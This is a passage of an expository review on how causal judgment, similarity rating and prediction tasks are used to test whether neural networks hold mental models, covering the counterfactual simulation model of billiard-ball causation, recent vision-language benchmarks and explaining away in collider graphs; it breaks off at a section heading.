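# Causal judgment, similarity rating and future prediction as tests of mental models in neural networks

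## What a mental model is, and what else could produce the same answers

A mental model is an inner representation that mirrors the parts and workings of a situation and can be used to answer several kinds of question about it. Psychologists have used the idea since the 1940s to explain how people anticipate events, reason from descriptions and decide what caused what. Psychologists can't observe mental models directly, so they ask people to judge causes, rate how alike two things are or predict what happens next, and then infer what kind of representation would produce those answers.

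Researchers can put the same questions to an artificial neural network, a program of many simple connected units whose connection strengths adjust during training. Some networks process images or videos of scenes, while language models, the kind behind chatbots, process text. A network that answers as a person would may contain something that works like a model of the situation. In machine learning this is usually called a world model, roughly the network's internal representation of the process that produces its input. The answers alone can't show whether a network has one, because quite different mechanisms can give the same answers. It also depends on what counts as a mental model, and psychologists have used the term in several senses.

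### Three uses of the term

In *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, the philosopher Renne Pesonen (2026) notes that there is no single theory of mental models and that some research programmes using the idea have little to do with each other. Most of the experiments on neural networks draw on one of three versions of the idea.

The oldest account is in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who started from the fact that people can predict events by thinking. An engineer, for example, can establish that a bridge will bear a train before anyone builds the bridge. Craik described three steps. The mind translates outside events into symbols, manipulates the symbols to produce new ones, and translates those back into expectations about the world. Machines could already do this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement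 of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it traced the height of the tide at a given place by adding together oscillations of different frequencies. Craik considered such a device a model because it has a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time.

He suggested that the nervous system does this too. An animal that carries a small-scale model of the world, and of its own possible actions, can try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arise. Craik's model therefore runs, starting from a present state and producing later ones, using fewer resources than the events themselves would. He added that every working model breaks down somewhere, because it lacks some property of the original or has one that the original lacks. This is useful to experimenters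 because errors in predictions can reveal what sort of model produced them.

Philip Johnson-Laird, whose book *Mental Models* appeared in 1983, wanted to explain how people with no training in logic draw conclusions from what they read or hear. The common view at the time was that people apply formal rules of inference to the logical form of sentences. In *Mental models and human reasoning*, Johnson-Laird (2010) argues that they instead imagine the possibilities that the premises allow. Suppose that either the market improves or Ann cannot retire, and not both. A reasoner builds one model for each possibility. Learning that Ann can retire eliminates the model in which she cannot, and in the remaining model the market improves. A conclusion is necessary if it holds in every model and possible if it holds in at least one, so a single counterexample refutes a claim that a conclusion must follow.

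These models are "iconic" as far as possible, meaning that their structure corresponds to the structure of what they represent. Suppose a listener learns that A is to the left of B and that B is to the left of C. Two further premises place D in front of A and E in front of C. The listener can arrange the five objects in a mental layout and see that D is left of E, which was not among the premises. A reasoner using formal rules would also have to infer from the first two premises that A is left of C. If E were in front of B instead, that step would be unnecessary, so the problem should be easier according to the rule theory. Johnson-Laird reports that experiments found no reliable difference. People did find problems much harder when a description fitted two layouts. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* gives a minimal example in which A is left of B and B is right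 of C, so the order could be A C B or C A B.

The number of models also matters outside spatial problems. In one study, members of the general public drew conclusions from pairs of "either/or" statements. Just over 20% of their conclusions were accurate when the statements specified "but not both", which left two possibilities open. Accuracy fell below 5% when the statements specified "or both", which left five. Princeton students did better on both versions, but their accuracy also fell, from about 75% to under 30%.

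The theory's most distinctive evidence comes from errors that its supporters found by running it as a computer program. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) describes an example. People are told that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. They are also told that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most people conclude that she must be looking at the TV. But the either/or statement could be true because of what Mark is doing, and Jane could then be kneeling with her back to the TV. People would make this mistake if their quick models represented what is true in each possibility but not what is false. A formal rule that produced the mistake would contradict the rules of valid inference.

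In later cognitive science, "mental model" often means a causal model, a representation of which things affect which. The standard formal version, developed largely by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities attached. A causal graph distinguishes observing an event from making it happen. Someone who finds broken plates on the floor may infer that somebody bumped the table, but someone who throws the plates down on purpose learns nothing about bumps, because the throw replaced the usual causes of plates falling.

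Mental models also support reasoning about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* uses the example of whether a patient would have survived without a treatment. To answer, a reasoner has to keep the patient and the background conditions the same, remove the treatment, and work out the consequences. In Johnson-Laird's account, the reasoner holds two temporary scenarios in mind and compares them, while Pearl's account requires an explicit causal structure from which the reasoner can compute the altered outcome.

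All three versions have parts that correspond to parts of the situation, and all three use one representation to answer many questions. They differ in what the parts are and what happens to them. Craik's model changes over time. Johnson-Laird's is a small set of possibilities that a reasoner inspects and compares. A causal graph represents dependencies and probabilities, and may not include the locations of objects. The versions can also be combined. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) gives Craik's proposal a probabilistic form, in which people run rough simulations of objects and forces several times, with some uncertainty about the starting positions.

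Researchers disagree about how much a model must resemble its target. Johnson-Laird and Ragni read Craik as requiring only the same relation between inputs and outputs, whereas they require matching structure. On that reading of Craik, anything that gives the right answers is a model, including a long enough list of answers. But Craik's own account requires more. He says that the tide predictor works in the same way as the tide "in certain essential respects", and he points to the oscillations it combines. Pesonen is less strict. He holds that a model represents whatever it lets its user draw useful inferences about, for some purpose, and that it need not be accurate to do so. Even so, he grants that a model could hardly support correct and non-trivial inferences without capturing something important about its target, such as its causal structure. That is why behavioural tests are worth running.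 If a system gives enough correct answers to enough different questions, some shared structure becomes the likely explanation. How many questions are needed, and how different they must be, depends on what else could produce the same answers.

### What else could give the same answer

A dozen plates are stacked on a kitchen table, a few centimetres from the edge, with the larger plates toward the top. A child is running around the room. Will the stack fall?

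A system with a model of the scene represents the plates, their sizes and weights, the table and its edge. It simulates a small jolt, works out how the plates would shift, and finds that many such jolts send them over the side. The system can use the same representation to answer questions that nobody had in mind when they set up the scene. Battaglia and colleagues list examples for a precarious stack of dishes, such as which objects would fall first, in which direction, how far, and what else they might knock down.

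A feature-based mapping can give the same answer as a mental model without representing how the situation works. It is a learned link from observable features directly to an answer. For example, tall stacks fall more often than short ones, leaning stacks more often than straight ones, and stacks near the edge of a table more often than stacks in the middle. A weighted sum of these features predicts fairly well whether a given stack will fall, and it may predict this very well if the test contains only stacks like those in training.

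This kind of mapping is the main rival to a mental model, and it is what Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) had in mind when they contrasted pattern recognition with model-building in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They argue that a model adapts more easily when the question changes. For a tower of blocks, they ask what would happen if someone glued certain blocks together, made them of Styrofoam or lead, or jostled the table. A simulator can handle each variation with only a change to its starting conditions, while a mapping may need new features or new training. On our table, glue makes height a poor guide to falling, but a mapping trained without examples of glue would have no basis for adjusting its weights.

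Lake and colleagues make the same point about judgments of character. A simple cue could be that an agent who blocks another agent is bad, but this cue needs an exception if the blocked agent is a villain, and another if the box that agent was heading for contains something dangerous. Their main example of inflexibility was a network that had learned to play the Atari game Frostbite from about 924 hours of play. A person who understands the game can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to finish each level at the last moment. Lake and colleagues wrote that the network would need retraining to do this. Their judgment was about the networks of 2016 and is little evidence of what later ones can do. Later networks can still be tested the same way, by changing the goal while keeping the situation the same and checking how well the network still performs.

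A system could also answer by finding the remembered scene most like the present one and reporting what happened there. For example, it might predict that a tall stack near an edge will fall because a similar stack fell last month. People surely do this sometimes, and Battaglia and colleagues treated judgment from past examples as a serious alternative to simulation. Recall is a particular worry with language models, because their training text contains many accounts of falling dishes and may contain the published experiment and its results. A test can guard against recall by using cases unlikely to have a close match in memory. Battaglia and colleagues observe that a cast-iron skillet placed on the dishes would unsettle them far more than a paper plate would, and that people can tell this without having tried either. If the nearest stored case is a stack with one more ordinary plate on top,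 recall gives the same answer for the skillet and the paper plate.

The extreme alternative to a mental model is a lookup table, which pairs every exact scene and question with an answer. A table could be built to pass any finite test perfectly, so answers alone can't logically rule one out. But a complete table would have to be very large. If each of twelve plates can sit in ten sideways positions, there are a trillion arrangements, before anyone varies the weights or asks a second question. A network that handles new combinations well is therefore unlikely to hold a complete table, though it may still hold a partial one that happens to cover the test.

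Real systems can mix these methods. Lake and colleagues point out that a pattern recogniser can learn to imitate the results of a slow model and produce them quickly, and they think people do something similar. So a person may have a good model of the kitchen and still judge whether an object will fall by glancing at how far it leans. A network might likewise model some aspects of a scene and use shortcuts for the rest.

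### Why these three tasks

In a causal judgment task, people watch or read about an event and say what caused what. For example, they might judge whether a child made some plates fall by bumping the table just as a cat landed on it. On one influential view, the answer depends on whether the plates would have fallen without the bump. A recording of the event doesn't show that, but a mental model can supply the missing scenario. However, contact and timing are visible and point to the cause fairly reliably in ordinary scenes, so a correct answer may not require a model. A useful test needs cases in which these cues point to the wrong cause. Other versions of the task involve no physics and describe the causes, effects and probabilities in words.

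A similarity question mentions neither causes nor the future, but it leaves open which respects count, so the answer has to draw on whichever properties the rater's own representation makes prominent. Suppose a rater has to pick the odd one out from a leaning stack of plates, a leaning stack of books and a neat stack of plates. Someone who goes by the kind of object will pick the books, while someone who has stability in mind will pick the neat stack. Many such choices together give a picture of the representation, including parts that the rater might not be able to put into words. But a network can match people's ratings without having a mental model. Lake and colleagues cite work in which the internal features of networks trained to recognise objects predicted people's similarity ratings for pictures of common objects, and they regarded such networks as pattern recognisers. Ratings are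 more informative when things that look alike work differently.

Prediction, in which a subject sees the start of an event and says how it continues, is the test closest to what Craik had in mind. A model that runs forward should produce an answer even for arrangements that nobody has seen before, and it should make characteristic mistakes. Battaglia and colleagues included a delicately balanced tower of blocks that would have stood according to exact physics, but people judged it to be one of the least stable in the set. A simulation with slightly uncertain positions would make the same mistake, because nearly every arrangement close to the true one collapses. A mapping from visible features could perhaps make it too, so one prediction repeated over many similar scenes is weaker evidence of a mental model than several different predictions about the same scene.

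### Activations, probes and interventions

Researchers studying people mostly have to rely on behaviour of this kind, but with a network they can also record everything between the input and the answer. A network usually has an input layer that takes in the image or text, hidden layers that transform it step by step, and an output layer that gives the response. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. The numbers that the units produce for a particular input are called activations, and they change with every new scene. Together, weights and activations make up the network's internals.

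A probe is a simple function that researchers train to read a property off the activations. To find out whether a network represents the weight of the bottom plate, they run it on many scenes in which they know that weight, record the activations at some layer as a list of numbers *h*, and fit a formula such as

estimated weight = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *w* assigns a multiplier to each activation and *b* is a constant. If the formula also gives good estimates for scenes that played no part in the fitting, then information about the plate's weight is present at that layer in an easily readable form. Researchers keep the function simple for a reason. A powerful one could work out the weight for itself from raw details of the image, and its success would then reveal more about the probe than about the network.

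Even a good probe may find information that has no effect on what the network does. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can intervene by changing an activation and seeing whether the answers change as predicted. With the probe above, they can replace *h* with *h* + *αw*, which raises the probe's estimate when *α* is positive, and leave the image unchanged. If the network uses this quantity as the plate's weight, its answers should now suit a heavier plate. For example, a light knock should shift the stack less. Any large disturbance inside a network is likely to change something, so the answers have to change in the direction that a heavier plate would call for, and a random disturbance of the same size shouldn't have the same effect.

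A convincing case that a network has a mental model therefore has to meet two requirements. First, a mental model must account for the network's answers, including its errors, better than rival explanations do, on scenes where those explanations predict different answers. A network could give humanlike verdicts on every stack of plates in a test by combining height and lean. Second, researchers must show that the internals resembling a model produce the answers, since a network could encode each plate's weight in a readable form without using it. Whether a network that met both requirements would also understand the scene is still disputed, partly because it depends on what understanding is taken to be.

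## Causal judgment about physical events

In the most developed version of the causal judgment task, a person watches short clips of billiard balls seen from above. Ball A and ball B roll in from the right and collide. B then either goes through a small gate in the left wall or misses it. The experimenter asks what role A played, and the person answers on a slider that runs from "prevented" through "neither" to "caused".

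Researchers often study causal judgment with written stories, but they then have to tell readers what would have happened otherwise, which may prompt readers to use that information. Viewers of a clip have to work out for themselves what would have happened, and experimenters can make this easy or hard by changing where B was heading.

Philosophers disagree about what makes A a cause here. According to process theories, A has to transmit something physical, such as force, to B. According to dependence theories, the outcome has to depend on A, so that B would have missed if A had not been there. The two accounts usually give the same answer, but they differ when B was already heading into the gate, because A then hits B without affecting whether it goes in. Clips of this kind can distinguish simulation from a feature-based mapping, which can use the visible contact and force but not the path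 B would have taken without A.

### Removing ball A and rerunning the scene

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, turn dependence into a procedure that gives a number for each clip. Like Battaglia and colleagues, they assume that people run rough physical simulations, and they imitate these with a physics engine, the part of a video game that works out how objects move. The procedure has four steps:

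1. Record the actual scene *S*, including the walls, the gate and the path of every ball, and note whether B went through the gate.
2. Remove ball A.
3. Run the scene again. B travels as before until the moment when A would have hit it. After that, the engine turns B's direction of travel by a small random angle at every time step.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the outcome differs from the one in the clip.

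The proportion of reruns with a different outcome is the predicted strength of the causal judgment:

strength = P(outcome′ ≠ outcome | *S*, remove A)

Here *outcome* is what B did in the clip and *outcome′* is what B does in a rerun.

Suppose that B goes through the gate in two clips. In the first, B misses in 170 of 200 reruns without A, so the strength is 0.85. In the second, B misses in 60 of 200, so the strength is 0.30. A few degrees' difference in B's original heading is enough to produce this gap, so the clips may look much the same, with equal speeds and a similar knock. Someone who judges by simulation should call A a strong cause in the first clip and a weak one in the second, while someone who judges by contact should rate them equally. When B misses the gate in the actual clip, the share of reruns in which it goes in measures how far A prevented it from doing so.

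The random turns represent the viewer's uncertainty about where B would have gone. To set their size, the researchers asked 82 people whether B would have gone through without A in 18 clips. Turns with a standard deviation of 0.9 degrees matched the average answers best, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.86 without randomness, because an exact engine predicts a definite outcome even in close calls, where people are unsure.

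### Clips with identical collisions

In a preliminary study, one group of 41 people judged whether B would have gone through without A, and another group of 41 judged what A had caused or prevented. The two sets of average ratings correlated at 0.96 across 18 clips. But the clips differed in what happened as well as in what would have happened without A, and Gerstenberg and colleagues accepted that the visible events alone might explain the ratings.

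Their next experiment removed that possibility by using pairs of clips in which the balls moved in exactly the same way. In one pair, A knocks B away from the gate. A brick blocks B's original path in one clip, so B would have missed anyway, and in the other clip the brick is elsewhere. People judged that A prevented B from going through the gate only when the brick was out of the way. Other pairs used a teleport that, when on, would have moved B to another spot on the table, from which it would have gone into the gate. The layout was the same in both clips, and the only visible difference was a red cross showing that the teleport was off. People's judgments changed with the cross, even though most of them had probably had little experience with teleports.

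The ratings depended little or not at all on how close B actually came to the edge of the gate. A got about the same causal rating when B barely went in as when B went through the middle, provided that B would have missed without A in both cases.

Causal and counterfactual judgments matched more closely when people answered the counterfactual questions first. These people saw a replay without A after each answer, and their later causal ratings correlated with their counterfactual ones at 0.99. The correlation was 0.92 among people who gave causal ratings first, and they also gave A somewhat more credit in a few clips where B would have gone in regardless. The first group may have learned from the replays what would have happened, or the questions may have drawn their attention to it. The 0.92 correlation is therefore the better guide to how people judge causes unprompted.

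### More than one cause

Removing a ball is too simple a test when there are two possible causes. If A and B hit a stationary ball, E, at the same moment, and either hit alone would have sent E through the gate, then removing just one of them doesn't change the outcome. By this test, neither is a cause, but people hold both responsible.

The full counterfactual simulation model therefore asks several questions. A ball has to make some difference to where or when E ends up, or it doesn't count as a cause at all. For a ball that passes this filter, four further tests settle how much of a cause it was:

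- Whether: would E have done something different (gone in or missed) if the ball had been absent?
- How: would E have gone in at a slightly different place or time if the ball had started from a slightly different position?
- Sufficient: would the ball have made the difference if the other ball had been absent?
- Robust: would the ball still have made the difference if the other ball had started somewhere slightly different?

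The predicted rating is a weighted sum:

rating = α + *D* × (β₁ whether + β₂ how + β₃ sufficient + β₄ robust)

where *D* is the probability that the ball passes the filter, α is a baseline and the βs are weights that the researchers fit to people's ratings. Gerstenberg and colleagues left out robustness when fitting the formula because it was almost the same as the "whether" test in their clips. The fitted baseline was about 11 on a scale from 0 to 100, with weights of about 29 for whether, 25 for how and 32 for sufficient. The table puts the simulated values for five kinds of clip into the formula.

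| Clip | Ball | Whether | How | Sufficient | Rating from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: B hits A, which hits E | B | 1.00 | 1 | 0.67 | 87 |
| | A | 0.34 | 1 | 0 | 46 |
| Joint causation: E needs both hits | A or B | about 0.9 | 1 | about 0.1 | 66 |
| Overdetermination: either hit would do | A or B | 0.01 | 1 | about 1 | 68 |
| Preemption: A hits E just before B would have | A | 0.23 | 1 | 1.00 | 75 |
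| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Double prevention: B knocks away A, which was about to block E | B | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The researchers tested this on 41 people and 32 clips. The "whether" test alone correlated with average ratings at 0.61. Adding "how" raised this to 0.82, and adding "sufficient" raised it to 0.87. For comparison, they built a model that predicts ratings from ten visible features, such as a ball's initial speed, its contact with E and the change in E's direction. Its correlation was 0.77.

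On its own, removing a ball and rerunning the scene predicted people's ratings worse than a list of visible features did. But by far the most heavily weighted feature was whether force passed from the ball to E, which the researchers coded identically to their "how" test. The full simulation model therefore mainly adds predictions of what would have happened with one ball or the other missing. These improved the fit even though the model used fewer adjustable weights than its rival, but the gap between 0.77 and 0.87 is small enough that a network could easily look humanlike without simulating anything.

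Preemption remains a problem for the theory. Nearly everyone rated A close to the maximum and B at zero, a sharper contrast than the formula produces. Some people also gave most weight to how E came to go in, while others cared more about whether it would have gone in otherwise. In the double prevention clip, where B never touches E, some people rated B near zero and others rated it highly. The average rating describes neither group well, so a network that matches it may not judge as any particular person does.

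### Where people look

If people simulate the path B would have taken without A, they might look along it. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017) recorded the eye movements of three groups of ten people. The first group judged whether A had caused or prevented the outcome, the second judged whether B would have gone through without A, and the third judged only how cleanly B had gone through or missed.

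The researchers counted how many eye movements before the collision landed near the path B would have taken past the collision point if A had not been there. These made up 23% of eye movements in the causal group and 22% in the counterfactual group, but only 6% in the group that judged the outcome. The causal instructions avoided any mention of what would have happened, so people apparently looked for this information on their own.

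These looks came before the collision, so they were strictly predictions about a hypothetical future. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that people were gathering in advance the information they would need to answer the question at the end. A second analysis followed people's gaze until B reached the wall or the gate and showed the same difference between groups. It is harder to interpret because A often rolled along the path that B would have taken, so a look at that path could have been a look at A. Within the causal group, the simulation model fitted the ratings better for people who made more of these looks (a correlation of 0.79), but this result is based on only ten people. Eye movements also don't show how people used the information they gathered. They still provide more evidence than ratings do, and an account in which people judge causation from contact alone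 would not predict them.

### Giving the task to a network

Researchers can show the clip itself to a network that accepts video. If a network accepts only still images, they can draw the scene with arrows for the balls' paths. The network then doesn't have to track motion, but it does have to interpret the arrows. Either kind of network gives a number from 0 to 100, as people do with the slider.

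To compare a network with people, researchers average its ratings for each clip over several runs and correlate these averages with the average human ratings across clips. This can reveal that a network rates the wrong clips highly even if its overall average matches the human one. The agreement between two halves of the human participants shows how high the correlation could reasonably be. The correlation that a feature-based mapping achieves when fitted to the same clips shows how well a network could do without simulating the events.

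Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, gave the gate task to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They tested GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus, Fuyu-8B, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2, all now several generations old. The images were stills with arrows. The researchers asked how far each model agreed that B had gone through or missed the gate, and then whether B would have gone through without A, rather than asking what A had caused.

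On the counterfactual question, Fuyu's ratings were closest to people's, with a regression coefficient of 0.42 and an R² of 0.185 (R² is roughly the share of variation in human ratings that the system's ratings account for). The same analysis between humans gave a coefficient of 0.85 and an R² of 0.70. GPT-4V answered 100 every time, and LLaMA-Adapter V2 gave no valid answers. Even on the question about what B had actually done, Claude 3's ratings had a slight negative relationship with people's.

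Most of these systems couldn't report which way the balls were moving, although the prompt explained the arrows and the balls always moved from right to left. Fuyu, the best performer, answered "pink" whenever the researchers asked for the colour of the white background, probably because the prompt mentioned a pink gate. A system that can't see the scene correctly has no accurate scene to simulate, so its failure gives little information about whether it could reason about causes. Fuyu's modest success is also hard to attribute to a mental model.

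The same researchers used images from Zhou, Smith and colleagues (2023). That paper, *Mental Jenga*, had extended the simulation model to physical support. Each image showed a stable pile of 6 to 19 blocks. The systems estimated how many blocks would fall if somebody removed a particular one, then rated how responsible that block was for keeping the others up. GPT-4V and Fuyu estimated the number of falling blocks better than a random baseline and came fairly close to people. But Fuyu and Claude 3 gave every block a responsibility rating of 100, while Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2 gave every block 50. GPT-4V's ratings varied, but their R² with people's ratings was 0.027, compared with 0.268 between people.

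If one simulation had produced both answers, the blocks that bring down more of the pile should have received higher ratings, but Fuyu's ratings were constant. Comparing answers to related questions is a useful check on any network, even where no human data exist.

### Newer tests

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of models with people. The researchers converted 258 published experiments into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments cover physical and causal reasoning, along with social, moral and other everyday judgments. For each experiment, the researchers compared average human and model answers item by item, using ten runs of each model. The best R² was 0.59 for experiments in text, 0.58 for those with images and 0.43 for those with video. Two halves of the human data agreed at 0.92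 to 0.95. Larger and newer models matched people better, but the improvement was much slower than on tests of mathematics or coding.

These averages cover many kinds of task, so they don't show how a current system would do on the gate task. They do suggest that video, the format the gate task was designed for, remains the hardest. An R² of 0.59 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, the same as the ten visible features achieved on the three-ball clips. The two results come from different experiments, and researchers tuned only the features, not the language models, to people's ratings. Still, a correlation of this size doesn't require counterfactual simulation.

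Most other recent tests score systems against correct answers or against judges' opinions of an explanation. Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, asked eight open vision-language models about everyday photographs, for example what would happen to the umbrellas on a beach if a strong wind blew from the mountains. The models' written answers scored 6 to 8 out of 10. When the models first had to write the causes as a chain, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple", seven of the eight scored below 2.5 on the chains. Hoang and Hasan express the difference as

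abstraction gap = (text score − chain score) / text score

so a model with 7 for text and 2 for chains has a gap of 5/7, or about 0.71. One model had almost no gap.

They take the gap as a sign that fluent explanations can hide a lack of causal structure. Many of the failed chains were blank or badly formed, which could mean that the models had trouble with the format. But training on 45,000 examples with chains should have taught them the format, and it did not close the gap for most models. Even a perfect chain is still text, and a system could learn from written descriptions that wind topples umbrellas, then produce the chain without representing the wind, the umbrellas or even the photograph. The test shows that good causal prose is weak evidence for a mental model, and good chains would be only slightly stronger evidence.

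Gao, Wu and Chang (2026) designed *CCRV-Bench* to make such shortcuts less useful. They wrote questions about 100 photographs, asking what affects what, what will happen next, why something is in its present state and what would happen if it were changed. They then altered each question in four ways: replacing object names with labels such as "Node_A", requiring the coordinates of the relevant object, adding a false statement that the system had to reject, and demanding a very short answer. A response earned credit for the causal mechanism only if it identified the right objects, and for the conclusion only if it got both the objects and the mechanism right.

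On the original questions, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 89.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 89.3%. With the added requirements, Gemini lost 29.7 points and GPT-5.5 lost 10.4, so their similar scores on the original questions concealed a large difference. Asking for coordinates lowered scores the most on average across the 14 systems tested, but a system can understand a scene and still be bad at coordinates. Adding a false statement raised the causal reasoning scores of all 14 systems. The statement may have pointed them to the object that mattered.

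*CausalVLBench* (2025) gets closer to the removal step in the gate task. It tests whether vision-language models can predict how pictures of a pendulum, flowing water and a circuit would differ if one part were changed. It separately scores changes that should affect something else in the picture. This is sensible because a system that copied the other values from the original picture would be right whenever nothing else was supposed to change.

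Tests of networks that generate video have a different limitation. *YoCausal* (2026) ranks such networks on causality, and its ranking agrees fairly well with people's preferences among the generated videos (Kendall's τ of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings). This agreement is about which networks are better overall, so it doesn't show whether any of them would agree with people about a particular collision.

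### Clips that separate simulation from cues

A yes or no answer to "did A cause B to go through?" is even less informative than a good explanation, because a network that answered yes after every collision would often be right. Such answers also lose the differences in degree that the simulation model predicts. Predicted strengths of 0.85 and 0.55 both become a yes, although people's ratings would differ.

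Ratings of well-chosen pairs are much more useful. For example, a hard knock from A might speed B into a gate it would have reached anyway, while a light touch might turn a certain miss into a hit. Speed and force suggest that A mattered more in the hard knock, but simulation suggests that it mattered more in the light touch. The brick pairs are a stronger test because the balls' speeds, contacts and paths are identical in both cases, so any cue based on them must give the same rating for both.

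A network could still pass the brick test by learning that a brick near B's path lowers the rating for prevention. Experimenters can guard against this by also moving the brick between two places that B would never have reached, which should leave the rating unchanged. They can also vary how close B comes to the edge of the gate, since that had little effect on people's ratings. The teleport pairs are harder to pass with a learned cue, because the network has to apply a rule from the instructions to a path that B never takes. Experimenters can also guard against recall by using new clips, which are easy to generate with a physics engine.

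When removing a ball leaves only B, a network might simply extend B's incoming path in a straight line and check whether it meets the gate. This could count as either a very small simulation or a fairly elaborate cue. The three-ball clips are more demanding because removing one ball can cause a collision between the other two that never happened in the clip. People also found these clips harder, and the simulation model needed 2 degrees of noise to match their answers, compared with 0.9 for the two-ball clips.

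*Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) lists three requirements for counterfactual simulation: a mental model that can generate events, the ability to change something in it, and the capacity to work out what follows. To find where a network fails, an experimenter could first ask it where a lone ball will go, then remove a ball from the picture and ask again, and finally ask it to imagine the removal. A network that fails only the last question can predict motion but can't set aside what it has seen.

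Disagreement with people is also ambiguous, because a network with an accurate model of the table would match their judgments less well than one with a slightly noisy model. The exact physics engine, which computes precisely where every ball would have gone, correlated with people's counterfactual judgments at only 0.86 in the one-cause experiment and 0.83 in the three-ball one. People's particular mistakes can help to tell such networks apart. In one three-ball clip, people thought that E would probably have slipped past A and into the gate if B had been absent, although that would have taken a good deal of luck. In another, they were less sure about a ball arriving at an angle than about one arriving almost straight on, although the noisy simulation treated the two alike. A network that made the same mistakes would resemble people in a way that neither exact physics nor the current simulation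 model does.

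## Causal inference over small graphs

Many causal questions don't come with a sequence of events to replay. Someone who comes home to broken plates on the kitchen floor might think of two likely causes, that the child bumped the table or that the cat jumped on it. They then have to judge how likely each one is, and how to revise that judgment if a neighbour mentions that the cat was out all evening. Psychologists study this kind of reasoning by telling people how a few variables affect each other, or by showing them a series of cases, and then asking for probabilities. These descriptions fit into a paragraph, so researchers can give them to a language model almost unchanged, without images that the model might misread.

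The plates are an example of a collider, a causal graph in which arrows from two causes meet at one effect:

child bumps the table → plates break ← cat jumps on the table

Colliders, in which two causes share an effect, make good tests because reasoning by association can give the wrong answer. Suppose some plates are broken, and either a cat's jump or a bump could have broken them. Someone using the graph who learns that the cat jumped should think a bump less likely, because the jump already accounts for the damage. Someone reasoning by association alone might think a bump more likely, because both causes go along with broken plates.

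### How far one cause explains away another

To put numbers on this, psychologists usually combine the causes with a rule called the noisy-OR. Each cause that is present gets a separate chance to produce the effect, and so does the background, which stands for everything else that might break plates. The effect fails to occur only if all of them fail:

P(effect | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

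C₁ and C₂ are 1 when a cause is present and 0 when it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the background rate.

Suppose that the child bumps the table on half of all evenings and the cat jumps on it on half, independently of each other. Each has a strength of 0.8, and the background rate is 0.1. The plates then break with these probabilities:

| Causes present | Calculation | Probability of broken plates |
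|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 |
| One | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Both | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.964 |

Now the plates are broken and the cat was out. The probability of breakage was 0.82 if the child bumped the table and 0.10 if nobody did. Both cases were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the child bumped the table is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10), or 0.89. If the cat did jump, the same calculation gives 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82), or 0.54. If we don't know whether the cat jumped, the probability is 0.66.

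Lowering belief in one cause on learning that another was present is called explaining away. Its size is the difference between the two conditions:

EA = P(C₁ | effect, C₂ absent) − P(C₁ | effect, C₂ present) = 0.89 − 0.54 = 0.35

Before anyone looks at the floor, however, the probability of a bump by the child is 0.5 whether or not the cat jumped. A reasoner who gives different answers in those two cases commits a Markov violation, treating two variables as related when the graph makes them independent. The size of the violation is the absolute difference between the two answers. The causes also stay independent if the plates are found intact, since the probability of a bump is then 0.17 whether or not the cat jumped.

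Learning that one cause is present should lower belief in the other only when the effect has occurred. A network that always raises or always lowers its rating would fail part of the test.

### What people do with a collider

In *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (2017), Rehder and Waldmann compared people who read about causal relationships with people who saw samples of data. Later researchers compared language models with 48 New York University undergraduates who only read descriptions.

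Each student learned about three variables from economics, meteorology or sociology, fields in which the researchers expected students to know little. In one version, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility, and a sentence explains how. To further reduce the influence of prior knowledge, some students read that high urbanization causes *low* mobility. The students took a test on the material, then answered eleven questions on a slider from 0 to 100 while a drawing of the graph stayed on the screen.

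The descriptions gave no strengths or rates, so the questions have no single correct numerical answer. The graph only constrains how the answers should relate to each other. The students' answers fitted the graph in that they rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present. But their explaining away averaged only about 0.09, and they rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. Rehder and Waldmann call this associative tendency the "rich-get-richer" principle.

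The slider may have contributed because it started at 50, which could have drawn answers toward the middle. The students' highest and lowest average ratings were 66 points apart, but even if the slider shrank every difference by a third, an effect of 0.35 would still appear as about 0.23. The slider also couldn't produce a Markov violation where there was none.

A psychological model called the mutation sampler offers a fuller explanation. It assumes that a reasoner starts from a state where every variable is present or every variable is absent, moves at random among the graph's possible states, and counts how often each one comes up. The counts approach the correct probabilities after enough steps, but after only a few they give too much weight to the starting states, so the causes seem to go together and explaining away is weak. The model fits the students' answers best with about four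 steps. On this account, the students have the right graph and make errors because they don't explore it for long enough.

### Language models on the same questions

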